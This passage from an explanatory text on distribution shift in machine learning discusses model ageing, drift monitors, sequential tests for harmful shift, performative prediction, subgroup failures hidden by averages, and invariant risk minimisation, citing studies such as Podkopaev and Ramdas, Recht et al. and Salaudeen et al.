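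The models would disagree on some predictions even without drift, because the four-year model has more data and because two models trained on different samples from one unchanging distribution also differ in their predictions for individuals. The 10% figure therefore reflects both the choice of window and ordinary sampling variation. Even so, a lender or benefits office that used such models would treat some people differently depending on the window it chose, and the accuracy scores would give it almost no reason to prefer one window over the other.

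Höltgen and Williamson trace the problem to how few people match any one description x when a table records many attributes. The proportion of those people with a high income can change a lot depending on whether the data cover ten years or twenty. They ask why, if the distribution depends on the year, it should not also depend on the day or the second. A distribution for each second would be useless because nobody could collect enough examples to estimate it. Any usable distribution therefore has to combine data from moments that differ, and the analyst chooses how long a period to include.

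In another experiment, they trained models on 2014 data and tested them on each later year, and accuracy fell every year. Inflation probably explains some of this, because the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and wages rise while that threshold stays fixed. The decline is compatible with the finding that adding three older years to the training data made little difference to accuracy, because older records also enlarge the sample, which can offset the harm from their age.

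### Error and the age of a model

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how models age, using 32 datasets from four fields. The datasets covered next-day temperature and humidity in Basel, patients' waiting times at four hospital clinics, departure delays at 15 American airports, and next-day prices of 11 shares. On each dataset they tried penalised linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a neural network. They simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 combinations of dataset and model type. In each simulation, they picked a random date, trained a model on the year before it, and divided the model's mean squared error some days or months later by its error at the time of training.

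The study found degradation in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. It set no threshold for degradation, so we can't tell from this figure how many models became much worse. The study used datasets without gaps or abrupt changes, and models that explained 70–90% of the variation at the start. Every task was to predict a number, and every deployment was simulated on old records. The result is evidence that standard models commonly degrade on data like this, but it does not estimate how many models in commercial use fail.

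Some models deteriorated steadily, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the typical error changed little, but the errors became more variable. The effect of drift also depended on the model. On the same weather data, a neural network began to fail after about a year, while linear regression stayed accurate for several years.

Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but does not fully explain. The contrast between models supports part of this, since the size of a drift cannot predict the harm by itself. But a frozen model's average error can change only if the data change. Vela and colleagues argue that their random starting dates minimised the effect of drift, but a steady trend moves the data equally far from the training set in a year whatever the starting date. A model can appear to age even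 on a stationary sequence. If neighbouring weeks resemble each other, as they do in weather, the model is most accurate just after its training period and gets worse as the resemblance fades.

Recurring drift also caused errors in predicting flight delays and hospital waits to rise and fall on a yearly cycle, although the original data showed no obvious seasons. On the weather data, a neural network trained on three months of records had larger seasonal swings in error, and higher peaks, than one trained on a full year. A longer window lets a model learn from every season, but it also includes older records.

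A measurement from October 2026 shows how hard it is to separate a model's age from the difficulty of the data. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) scores fraud detectors by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught. The F1 of a detector that was not retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive time windows. Retrained detectors scored 6–10% higher but also declined. The one retrained on the third window scored 0.30 in the first window and 0.22 in the fourth, although the fourth is closer in time to its training data. Later frauds therefore seem to have been harder for every model to detect. The fraud rate also fell from 3.49% to 3.13% between the second and third windows, and rarer fraud lowers the share of correct alarms even if the detector is as good as before.

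### What drift monitors measure

A company needs correct labels to measure a model's error rate directly, and these often come late. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower has defaulted. Many companies that monitor their models therefore track the inputs instead. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most models in production had no monitoring and that the rest were monitored mainly through their inputs.

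An input monitor compares recent data with a reference sample, often one variable at a time. Several measures of the difference are in use, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes, and the population stability index is among the simplest. Divide the values of a variable into bins, and let pᵢ and qᵢ be the shares of the reference and recent data in bin i. Then

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)·ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

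The index is zero when the shares match. If the car maker's mix of day and night photographs moves from 90/10 to 50/50, the index is 0.88, far above 0.25, a common threshold for a major shift.

That number would be the same for any classifier, but the new mix doesn't affect all classifiers equally. It nearly triples the error rate of the one that is wrong on 2% of photographs by day and 20% by night, and does no harm to one that is equally accurate at both times. An alarm, or the lack of one, is evidence about whether the inputs have changed, but not about the labels.

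Large samples make the problem worse for monitors that rely on statistical significance. Suppose the share of night photographs rises from 10% to 10.2%, with a million photographs in each sample. A standard test gives a p-value below one in 100,000, so the change is almost certainly real. But it adds only 0.036 percentage points to the error rate of the classifier that is weak at night.

Other detectors track the model's errors. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) names several, including the Drift Detection Method, which raises an alarm when the running error rate climbs, and ADWIN, which discards older results when they differ too much from recent ones. Applied to errors, these methods come closer to measuring what a company wants to know, but they need labels. For the period before labels arrive, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*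 (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes calculating how much each variable contributed to each prediction and comparing these contributions between old and new data. This can filter out changes in variables that the model ignores. But the contributions depend only on the model and the inputs, so the method can't detect a change in the labels alone.

Engineers often say that drift metrics are a poor guide to performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the correlation between the two as weak and cites two studies. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, online shops and technology companies. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues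 (2024) interviewed 18 engineers and recorded "muting alerts" among their bad habits. Focus groups and interviews can establish that practitioners distrust the alarms, but they cannot measure a correlation, so the claim that it is weak rests on practitioners' experience. The weather models that stayed accurate through large seasonal changes are consistent with that claim, as is the day-and-night arithmetic, but neither shows how strong the correlation typically is.

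### A test for harmful shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm that should go off only if the error rate has risen by more than the user will accept. The user chooses a tolerance, ε, and the test looks for evidence that

R_Q > R_P + ε

Any shift that keeps the error rate below this line is benign, however different the inputs look. The method has three steps:

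1. Use held-out training-side data to calculate an upper confidence bound on R_P.
2. As labels from deployment arrive, keep updating a lower confidence bound on R_Q.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus ε.

In the car maker's case, the held-out error was 4% and the upper bound about 5.4%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the alarm goes off once the company can be confident that the error rate in deployment is above 7.4%. If the true rate has risen to 11%, a single check based on Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1,400 labelled photographs to set off the alarm.

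Engineers want to check a deployed model more than once, but an ordinary test with a 10% false-alarm rate has that rate only for a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. Repeating the test after every new label creates more chances of a false alarm, and in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations the share of runs with at least one soon passed 10%. They therefore use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below the chosen level. These bounds also adapt to the variance of the losses, so fewer labels are needed when mistakes are rare. The guarantee requires bounded losses and independent examples, but it allows the deployment distribution to keep drifting.

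They tried the test, with a tolerance of 10 points, on a small neural network trained on clean images of handwritten digits. Of several ways to distort the images, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it arguably looked the mildest to a human. In a second experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph with added fog, and only the heaviest fog consistently made these sets miss the right label too often. The networks are out of date, but the guarantee does not depend on the kind of model.

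When the distribution drifts, the test tracks the average error since monitoring began, so a long period of low error can hide a recent increase. Suppose the car maker's classifier has an error rate of 4% over 100,000 photographs, which then jumps to 11%. The running average passes 7.4% only after about 94,000 more photographs. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. With many tests running, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the guarantee is about the average time until the first one.

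### Estimating performance without current labels

If labels take months to arrive, a company may have to estimate its model's current error rate from old labels. Importance weighting does this under covariate shift, but Leest and colleagues (2026) show how it can fail when the company's own software causes the change. In their example, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening might fall because people listen less, in which case more of them will probably leave. It might also fall because the software failed to match some users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. The recorded inputs look similar in both cases, but in the second, users are no more likely to leave than before.

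They simulated each change, and both together, and compared three estimates of the model's F1 score. One estimate assumed that nothing had changed. Importance weighting assumed that the mix of users had changed. Optimal transport matched current records to old ones and borrowed their labels, which is reasonable if only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate:

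| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only for the kind of change it assumes, and both did worse under the mixed change than assuming no change at all. Finding the cause of a change is therefore part of estimating its effect. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists finding the cause among the challenges that practitioners report most often.

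Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both changes on old data that have labels. If ages are now missing for 60% of users, they delete ages from the old records at the same rate and fill the gaps as the live software does. They then reweight the old records to match the current population, using only variables the fault hasn't affected, run the model on the altered records and score it against the old labels. They tested this on the 12 public TableShift datasets and on data about subscriptions, taxi trips and loans, adding simulated faults. With missing values in the subscription data, the estimated accuracy was off by 3 points on average, compared with 5 for importance weighting and 13 for assuming no change. The method gave the smallest error in most comparisons.

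The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help. In a simulated twelve-week deployment where labels arrived 37 days late, one fault removed profile data for many users, but fixing it would have helped little. In the last week, refreshing out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

In week 8 of that deployment, performance dropped sharply and the estimate missed it. The share of users who left nearly doubled that week, and performance dropped even without the simulated faults. The cause of the drop is unknown, but the method assumes that users with the same unaffected attributes behave as they did before. If they don't, the estimate would miss changes like this one. The main experiments also assumed that engineers had already identified every fault.

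### A bet against exchangeability

A conformal martingale monitors data for any departure from exchangeability. It is like the running winnings of a gambler who bets that the order of the data matters, and large winnings are evidence that it does.

Each new photograph receives a score for how strange it is compared with the others so far. The score might be the photograph's distance from the most similar earlier one or, if labels are available, the size of the model's error. The p-value is the share of photographs so far that are at least as strange as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the sequence is exchangeable, the new photograph is equally likely to take any place in the ranking by strangeness, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of one another.

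The gambler starts with $1 and bets on low p-values. In a simple version, the capital grows by half if the next p-value is below 0.5 and halves otherwise. Under exchangeability the two results are equally likely and the game is fair. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches $20 to one in 20, so an alarm at $20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the game lasts. If strange photographs become common and 70% of the p-values fall below 0.5, the capital typically reaches $20 after about 40 photographs.

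This procedure needs neither a fixed sample size nor a model of how the data might change. But in simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that it responded much the same to a slow drift that left the error rate acceptable as to one that did serious harm, even with scores based on the model's mistakes. It detected only sharp changes consistently. When the shift had already happened before monitoring began, it detected nothing, because the deployment data were exchangeable among themselves. A changed distribution can also last long enough to look normal, after which the gambler starts to lose money. These results come from the proponents of a rival test, but they follow from the design, because the martingale compares the data with their own past rather than with the error rate the company accepted at the start.

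### Shifts relative to an observer

Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, argues that whether data look shifted depends on the observer and what they record. Suppose a warehouse robot puts objects into a container, and a supervisor records only whether each attempt succeeds. The lighting, objects and background change, but the robot keeps succeeding at the same rate. The supervisor's record looks like repeated tosses of one coin, although a record of the camera images would show obvious shifts. Majumdar compares this to the digits of π, which look random under a simple statistical model even though anyone who recognises them can predict the next one. He calls a sequence "practically iid" relative to a detector if it raises no alarm.

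He turns this idea into a training method. A neural network converts each input into internal features, and training penalises both mistakes on the task and the profit of a conformal martingale that bets on the features in the order the data were collected. The network therefore has to discard whatever changed during collection, such as the colour of a table, as far as the task allows. The usual practice of shuffling the data would make this impossible, because it destroys the order that reveals the change.

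In one test, the first of two input numbers determined the label, except that Majumdar flipped 25% of the labels at random. The second number agreed closely with the label at the start of training and less closely by the end, and in the test data the agreement was reversed. Ordinary training relied on the second number and failed. A classifier that ignores the second number can be right at most 75% of the time, and the paper describes the new method as nearly matching this limit over ten runs. But an appendix reports an average of 63% over five runs with the same settings, and between 51% and 72% with other settings, so the result is less stable than the main text suggests. On coloured handwritten digits, the new method did about as well as an established method that requires knowing when the shift occurred. In a simulated robot task with 300 demonstrations, the new method remained reliable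 when the table and bowl changed colour, while ordinary training did much worse.

The method can remove only the kinds of variation that the training data contain. Majumdar points out that if colours vary between blue and green during training, the features may still depend on red. A weak detector may also miss a change that a better one would catch. The argument about observers has a similar limit. The supervisor's steady record covers only conditions the robot has already met, and it could look just as steady the day before a new kind of lighting made the robot fail. Still, the argument explains why two engineers can disagree about whether a shift has occurred when one has a chart of the inputs and the other a chart of the errors. The chart of errors is usually the relevant one for deciding whether to keep a model in service.

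### Data that respond to the model

Data can drift for reasons unrelated to the model, but many models also change the data they later receive. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt named this situation and defined it formally in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on D(θ). In the standard picture, D(θ) is the same for every θ.

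Suppose a festival publishes a forecast of its attendance, in thousands, and a high forecast attracts more visitors. On average, attendance is 10 + 0.5 times the forecast. The organisers begin with a forecast of 0, and 10 thousand people come. They retrain on that result and forecast 10, and 15 thousand come. They then forecast 15, and 17.5 thousand come. The gap between the forecast and 20 halves each time they retrain, and a forecast of 20 is right on average, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data that the model brings about returns the same model.

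A drift monitor would raise alarms during the first few rounds, and older attendance figures would be a poor guide to the next round, even though the rule linking attendance to the forecast never changed. Retraining works here because attendance responds weakly to the forecast. If each extra thousand in the forecast attracted 1,500 people instead of 500, the forecasts would go from 10 thousand to 25 thousand to 47.5 thousand and keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough and the loss function is sufficiently smooth and curved. A stable forecast need not be the best one. If high forecasts also made attendance more erratic, the organisers could reduce their average squared error by forecasting a little below 20 thousand.

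Deployment can also hide the outcomes that would reveal a model's mistakes. In three of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held, practitioners described systems whose actions had this effect. A recommendation system, for example, gives users no chance to respond to the items it leaves out. Similarly, if a hospital treats a patient early because of a model's warning and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a false alarm even if it was correct. A test for harmful shift that used these outcomes as labels would count some of the model's successes as errors.

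An attacker responds to the model in order to make it fail. The festival's organisers could learn how visitors react by trying different forecasts, and the reaction would probably be similar the next year. An attacker who studies the car maker's classifier may find a pattern that, when printed on a jacket, makes the classifier miss the person wearing it. The pattern may never have appeared in any photograph, so its past frequency is zero. Ordinary risk is an average over inputs, but against an attacker the relevant figure is closer to the highest error rate on any input the attacker can produce:

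max r(x), over all x in A

where A is the set of those inputs. A classifier that fails on one natural photograph in a million can fail every time if somebody can find and reproduce that photograph. More test photographs from P would reveal almost nothing about this maximum. Retraining on known attacks may also have only a temporary effect, because the attacker can study the new model too. Useful evidence comes instead from limits on what attackers can do, and from skilled people who try to break the model before attackers do.

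## The assumption of homogeneity: one dataset, many populations

Data differ between sources as well as between months. The car maker's photographs come from several cities and many cameras, and they show people walking, pushing prams and sitting in wheelchairs. Homogeneity is the assumption that such a dataset can be treated as a sample from one population. Anyone who reports a single error rate for the dataset relies on this assumption.

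In a narrow mathematical sense, the assumption can hardly be false. If 90% of the photographs come from a population P₁ and 10% from a population P₂, a random draw from the pile is a draw from the mixture 0.9·P₁ + 0.1·P₂, which is itself a distribution. But the weights may reflect only where the company sent its photographers. The average error depends on those weights, and so does any ranking of models based on it.

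### An average over two groups

Suppose that 1,000 test photographs each show one pedestrian, 900 of them on foot and 100 in wheelchairs. The company compares two classifiers by the share of pedestrians they detect:

| Classifier | On foot (900) | In wheelchairs (100) | All 1,000 | If the groups were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 50% | 87.8% | 71% |
| B | 87% | 80% | 86.3% | 83.5% |

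A detects 828 + 50 = 878 people and B detects 783 + 80 = 863, so A has the better average, even though it misses half of the wheelchair users. B does better overall once wheelchair users make up more than one in seven of the people on the road. Outside a rehabilitation clinic, where the two groups might be equally common, B is far better. As with the day and night photographs, only the mix of inputs has changed.

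The averages are also weaker evidence than the results for wheelchair users. By Hoeffding's inequality, the margin of error for 1,000 photographs is about 4 points, so A's overall lead of 1.5 points could easily be chance. B's 30-point lead among wheelchair users exceeds the margin for 100 photographs, which is nearly 14 points.

If the software could recognise wheelchairs, the company could detect 908 people by using B for the people in them and A for everyone else. But its engineers would notice this only if someone had recorded which photographs show wheelchairs.

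### What shuffling removes

When engineers pool photographs from several sources and shuffle them, they often discard the record of where each one came from. Pooling provides more training examples, and shuffling makes the training and test sets similar. But once the photographs are shuffled, their order no longer shows that they came from several populations.

Shuffling also hides which patterns vary from source to source. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Suppose 80% of the cows in photographs from one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in photographs from another. If the two sets are equally large, 85% of the cows in the pooled data stand on grass, and a classifier trained on them may learn to call green landscapes cows and so fail to recognize a cow on a beach. If the sets are kept apart, the difference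 between 80% and 90% is evidence that the link between cows and grass depends on where the photographs were taken, while the shape of a cow is the same in both countries.

Arjovsky and colleagues remark that shuffling data is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". Their real example is MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This discarded the evidence about which features of a digit are stable from one writer to the next.

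### The reference class problem

Recording groups raises the problem of which ones to use. Suppose a program that reads chest X-rays is wrong for 12% of all patients, 9% of women, 16% of people over 70 and 30% of people with fluid around the lungs. A 72-year-old woman with fluid around her lungs belongs to all four groups. Each figure is correct for its group, but none is simply the chance that the program is wrong about her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and the English logician John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century.

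An error rate for a narrower group may fit the patient better, but it is less certain because it is based on fewer cases. If the test data include only 40 women over 70 with this condition, the margin of error for that group is about 21 points. Adding her weight, her hospital and the make of the X-ray machine would shrink the group further, until she was its only member. The group's error rate would then be either 0% or 100%, and nobody would know which until her diagnosis was settled.

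Another response is that the right figure is the error rate among people who share all her recorded characteristics, x. That figure depends on what the hospital chose to record and also, as Höltgen and Williamson found with census records, on which years the data cover.

Which patients an X-ray program's error rate should cover depends partly on how the rate will be used. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy the program needs the average over the hospital's own patients. A doctor deciding whether to trust its reading of one woman's X-ray needs the rate for a narrower group that is still large enough to give a usable estimate. A published error rate usually describes the patients whose images the developers could obtain, and they may not match either group.

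### The ImageNet replication

Rankings based on the pooled average have often carried over to new data, which is a strong practical defence of using it. The best-known evidence, from the late 2010s, concerns image classifiers that are now obsolete. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, the leading benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. They took 10,000 new images from the same website and a similar period, and paid crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. They also made a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small images in ten categories.

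Accuracy was lower on the new test sets than on the old ones, by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random sampling could account for only about one point of this. The results also don't fit adaptive overfitting, even though researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for nearly a decade. Overfitting of that kind should have hurt the newest models most, since they had benefited from the most tuning. But each point of improvement on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. The ranking was almost unchanged. The top ImageNet model came third on the new images, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, was 64th on both sets.

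Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly as they had originally. A detail of how people filtered the images therefore changed accuracy by more than ten points. "Photographs of the ImageNet categories" covers more than one population, with different error rates, even when careful researchers follow the same procedure twice. The models' rankings changed much less than their error rates.

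### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested whether the same regularity holds for larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary held-out data against its accuracy on out-of-distribution data, meaning test data that came from another source, place or period, or that had been altered, for example by adding artificial fog. They scaled the axes to stretch differences in accuracy near 0% and near 100%.

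On this scale, most of the plots were close to straight lines. For models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, accuracy on test images from the same period explained 98% of the variation in accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018. Changing the architecture, adding training data or training for longer changed the models' accuracy, but they usually stayed close to the line.

These results suggested that developers could work on the ordinary test score alone, because the model that did best on it would also do best elsewhere. Spurious correlations are patterns, such as the grass behind the cows, that help a model on its training sources but reduce its accuracy elsewhere. The results seemed to show that these correlations do little harm in practice, because a model that gained accuracy by exploiting them should fall below the line, and few models did. Miller and colleagues wrote that better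 ordinary performance "reliably improves" performance on shifted data, but added that it might not be the only or best way to improve it.

They also gave a simple mathematical case in which such lines arise. Two classes of example form round clouds of points in a space of many dimensions, and a linear classifier separates them. The shift moves the centres of the clouds closer together or further apart, changes their spread, and adds a displacement in a random direction. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction the classifier uses, so the displacement hardly affects accuracy. If the distance between the centres shrinks to 0.7 times its former value and the spread stays the same, a classifier that was 97.7% accurate falls to about 92% and one that was 84% accurate falls to about 76%, so their order stays the same. The argument fails if the direction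 of the shift depends on the classifiers, as it does when an attacker chooses it.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, models learn to detect tumours and are tested on images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. This is a case of underspecification, in which many models score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere, so held-out accuracy doesn't help in choosing among them.

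*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports cases on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets in which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on the shifted data. It concludes that choosing a model by its ordinary test score, a common practice, can discard the best one. In the WhyShift results on tabular data, the relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy was sometimes very weak, which is another reason not to assume that the two always rise together.

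### Subsets where better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, applied the objection about averages to the line itself. Accuracy on a new source is an average over all its examples, so a positive trend in the average may conceal a large group in which the trend runs the other way. Their method for finding such groups, OODSelect, has four steps:

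1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same sources, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from those sources.
2. Run the models on data from a new source, and record which model classifies which example correctly.
3. Fix the size of the subset, give every new example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights until the correlation between the two accuracies is as low as possible.
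4. Measure the correlation on the chosen examples with models that had no part in choosing them.

The table shows, for each dataset, the largest subset found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation in the last column uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

| New source | Size of subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
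|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Photographs of everyday objects | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera site | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

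The X-ray models were trained on four public collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality. The new source was a fifth collection, from a single institution. MIT's account of the work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second.

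The correlation is weaker than that description suggests. A correlation of −0.46 means that ordinary accuracy explains about a fifth of the variation between models on those 55,000 images, so many models with good ordinary accuracy could also do well on them. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy anyone loses. If one model is 1 point worse than another on 77% of the patients and 10 points better on the other 23%, it is about 1.5 points better overall, and the loss to the majority is real but small.

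The pattern also doesn't have to hold for each of the 55,000 patients. Suppose that better models lose 3 points on 11,000 of them and do equally well on the other 44,000. Average accuracy on the whole subset then falls by 0.6 points, so the correlation for the subset is negative. The method looks for the largest subset that stays below a threshold, so it can easily add neutral cases to a smaller group on which better models do worse. When the subset size was set to 30,000 X-rays, the method selected a subset with a correlation of −0.99, which is much stronger evidence of a consistent reversal.

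### Would any search find a bad subset?

For two models, such a search almost always succeeds, because it only has to collect the cases that the worse model got right and the better one got wrong. With thousands of models, it could also pick up accidental patterns in their mistakes. Salaudeen and colleagues checked for this by using separate models for selection and final measurement. Accidental patterns in the first group should not recur in the second, but the negative correlations did. They were weaker but still present when the two groups had entirely different architectures. Random subsets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. The search can also find almost nothing, as it did with the sketches, where the correlation was no longer negative once it had to select 750 of the 3,929.

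Wrong labels are a harder problem. If an abnormal X-ray is labelled normal, better models will more often call it abnormal and be scored as wrong. Enough such images would produce a negative correlation without any spurious pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues answer that the most frequently misclassified examples, which should include many mislabelled ones, generally gave correlations near zero. But the 7,500 most misclassified X-rays had a correlation of −0.44. At hospital 5, the 2,500 most misclassified tissue images had a rank correlation of −0.74, whereas the 2,500 that OODSelect chose had one of +0.26. Difficulty or label errors could therefore explain part of the effect in these two datasets.

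The checks also used new models but the same patients, so they support the conclusion that another similar model would fail on those X-rays in the same way. They don't establish that next year's patients will include a similar group, or that anyone could recognise its members in advance. The best evidence on this point is medical. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or with an enlarged central chest area, groups a radiologist can identify. For the ordinary photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what the chosen images had in common. The descriptions were unreliable. One model described a set of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people as "x-ray or radiographic".

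There is good evidence that a positive trend can hide a reversal within a large group, but weaker evidence on how often the reversal comes from spurious correlations. Salaudeen and colleagues changed their wording accordingly. In the preprint they describe the positive trend as "often" a product of aggregation, while in the conference abstract they write only that it "can be" one.

### Whether the benchmarks test the right thing

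In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the choice of test data. A benchmark meant to measure resistance to spurious correlations must contain a shift that makes those correlations harmful. If cows stand on grass in the new country too, a model that recognises grass will pass. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes such a model, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They consider most of the leading datasets they examined misspecified for this purpose, because those datasets still showed accuracy on the line. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), describes one such condition, which is that correlations that don't reflect causes must reverse in the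 new data or become much weaker relative to the noise.

One can object that this defines good benchmarks as the ones on which ordinary training fails. If a correlation persists in most of the places where people use a model, perhaps it isn't spurious, and the line accurately describes deployment. But a correlation can persist on average and still harm the people who don't fit it. A system that infers occupation from gender may score well in every country and be wrong about female engineers in all of them. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different reference classes. A benchmark with natural shifts estimates how well a model will do on average in similar new places, while one that reverses the correlations measures how well it does on people who don't fit them.

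Errors in the training labels can also disrupt the usual positive correlation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation negative. A flexible model can fit a wrongly labelled example only by using an accidental detail, such as a mark in the corner of an image. These details rarely matter on ordinary test data, but if a shift changes many of them at once, their small effects add up and the model makes many more mistakes. Sanyal and colleagues found that larger datasets did not fix the problem and could make it worse.

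### Training on separate environments

Invariant risk minimisation, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses the information that shuffling destroys by keeping the training data in separate sets, called environments, such as different hospitals or countries. It looks for internal features of the input for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. In practice, inputs with the same features should have the same average label in every environment. In the cow example, shape meets this condition but grass does not.

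Searching for such features directly is too difficult, so the practical version adds a penalty to ordinary training. It minimises

Σ [R_e(f) + λ·(slope of R_e(w·f) at w = 1)²], summed over the environments e

where R_e is the risk in environment e, f is the model's numerical output, and w is a number that multiplies it. The larger λ is, the more the penalty counts. If multiplying the output by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the model pays a penalty.

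The test case was a coloured version of MNIST. The label was 0 for digits from 0 to 4 and 1 for digits from 5 to 9, except that Arjovsky and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels at random. They then coloured each digit red or green, so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A model that relies on colour learns to be about 85% confident, which is too high for the first training environment and too low for the second, so it incurs a penalty in both. A model that relies on shape incurs no penalty, because it is right 75% of the time in each.

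Ordinary training on the pooled data gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation gave 70.8% and 66.9%. An ordinary network given only grey digits reached 73%. Invariant risk minimisation therefore lowered accuracy on the training data but produced a rule that still worked when the colours changed.

### Why plain training often did as well

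Two of the four researchers behind invariant risk minimisation soon compared it with eight other training methods (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*). They used seven collections of images, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the others, and repeated everything with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 neural networks. When they chose settings using held-out data from the training environments, plain training on the pooled data averaged 67.0% accuracy, invariant risk minimisation 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%. No method beat plain training by more than a percentage point under any of the three ways they chose settings.

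Part of the explanation is that they gave plain training a fair chance, with a larger network than most earlier studies used, careful tuning, and training images that were randomly cropped, recoloured and flipped. These changes to the images work a little like the invariance methods, because a model trained on pictures of the same cow in many colours has less reason to rely on colour. The task matters too, because concept shift is probably small when people label images by sight. Arjovsky and colleagues had pointed out that a rule with no errors is then correct in every environment, so a flexible model with data from enough environments can approach it by ordinary training. And if relying on spurious correlations rarely lowers benchmark scores, as the 2025 criticism has it, a method that removes that reliance has little room to improve them.

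The coloured digits, where a spurious correlation certainly exists, show a different obstacle. When settings were chosen on held-out training data, invariant risk minimisation averaged 51.8% accuracy over the three environments and plain training averaged 52.0%. When settings were chosen on data from the test environment, the figures were 70.2% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation could produce a model that relied on shape, but the usual selection procedure didn't choose it, because a model that uses colour scores higher on held-out data pooled from the training environments. Choosing settings by that score reintroduced the reliance on a pooled average that the method was meant to avoid.

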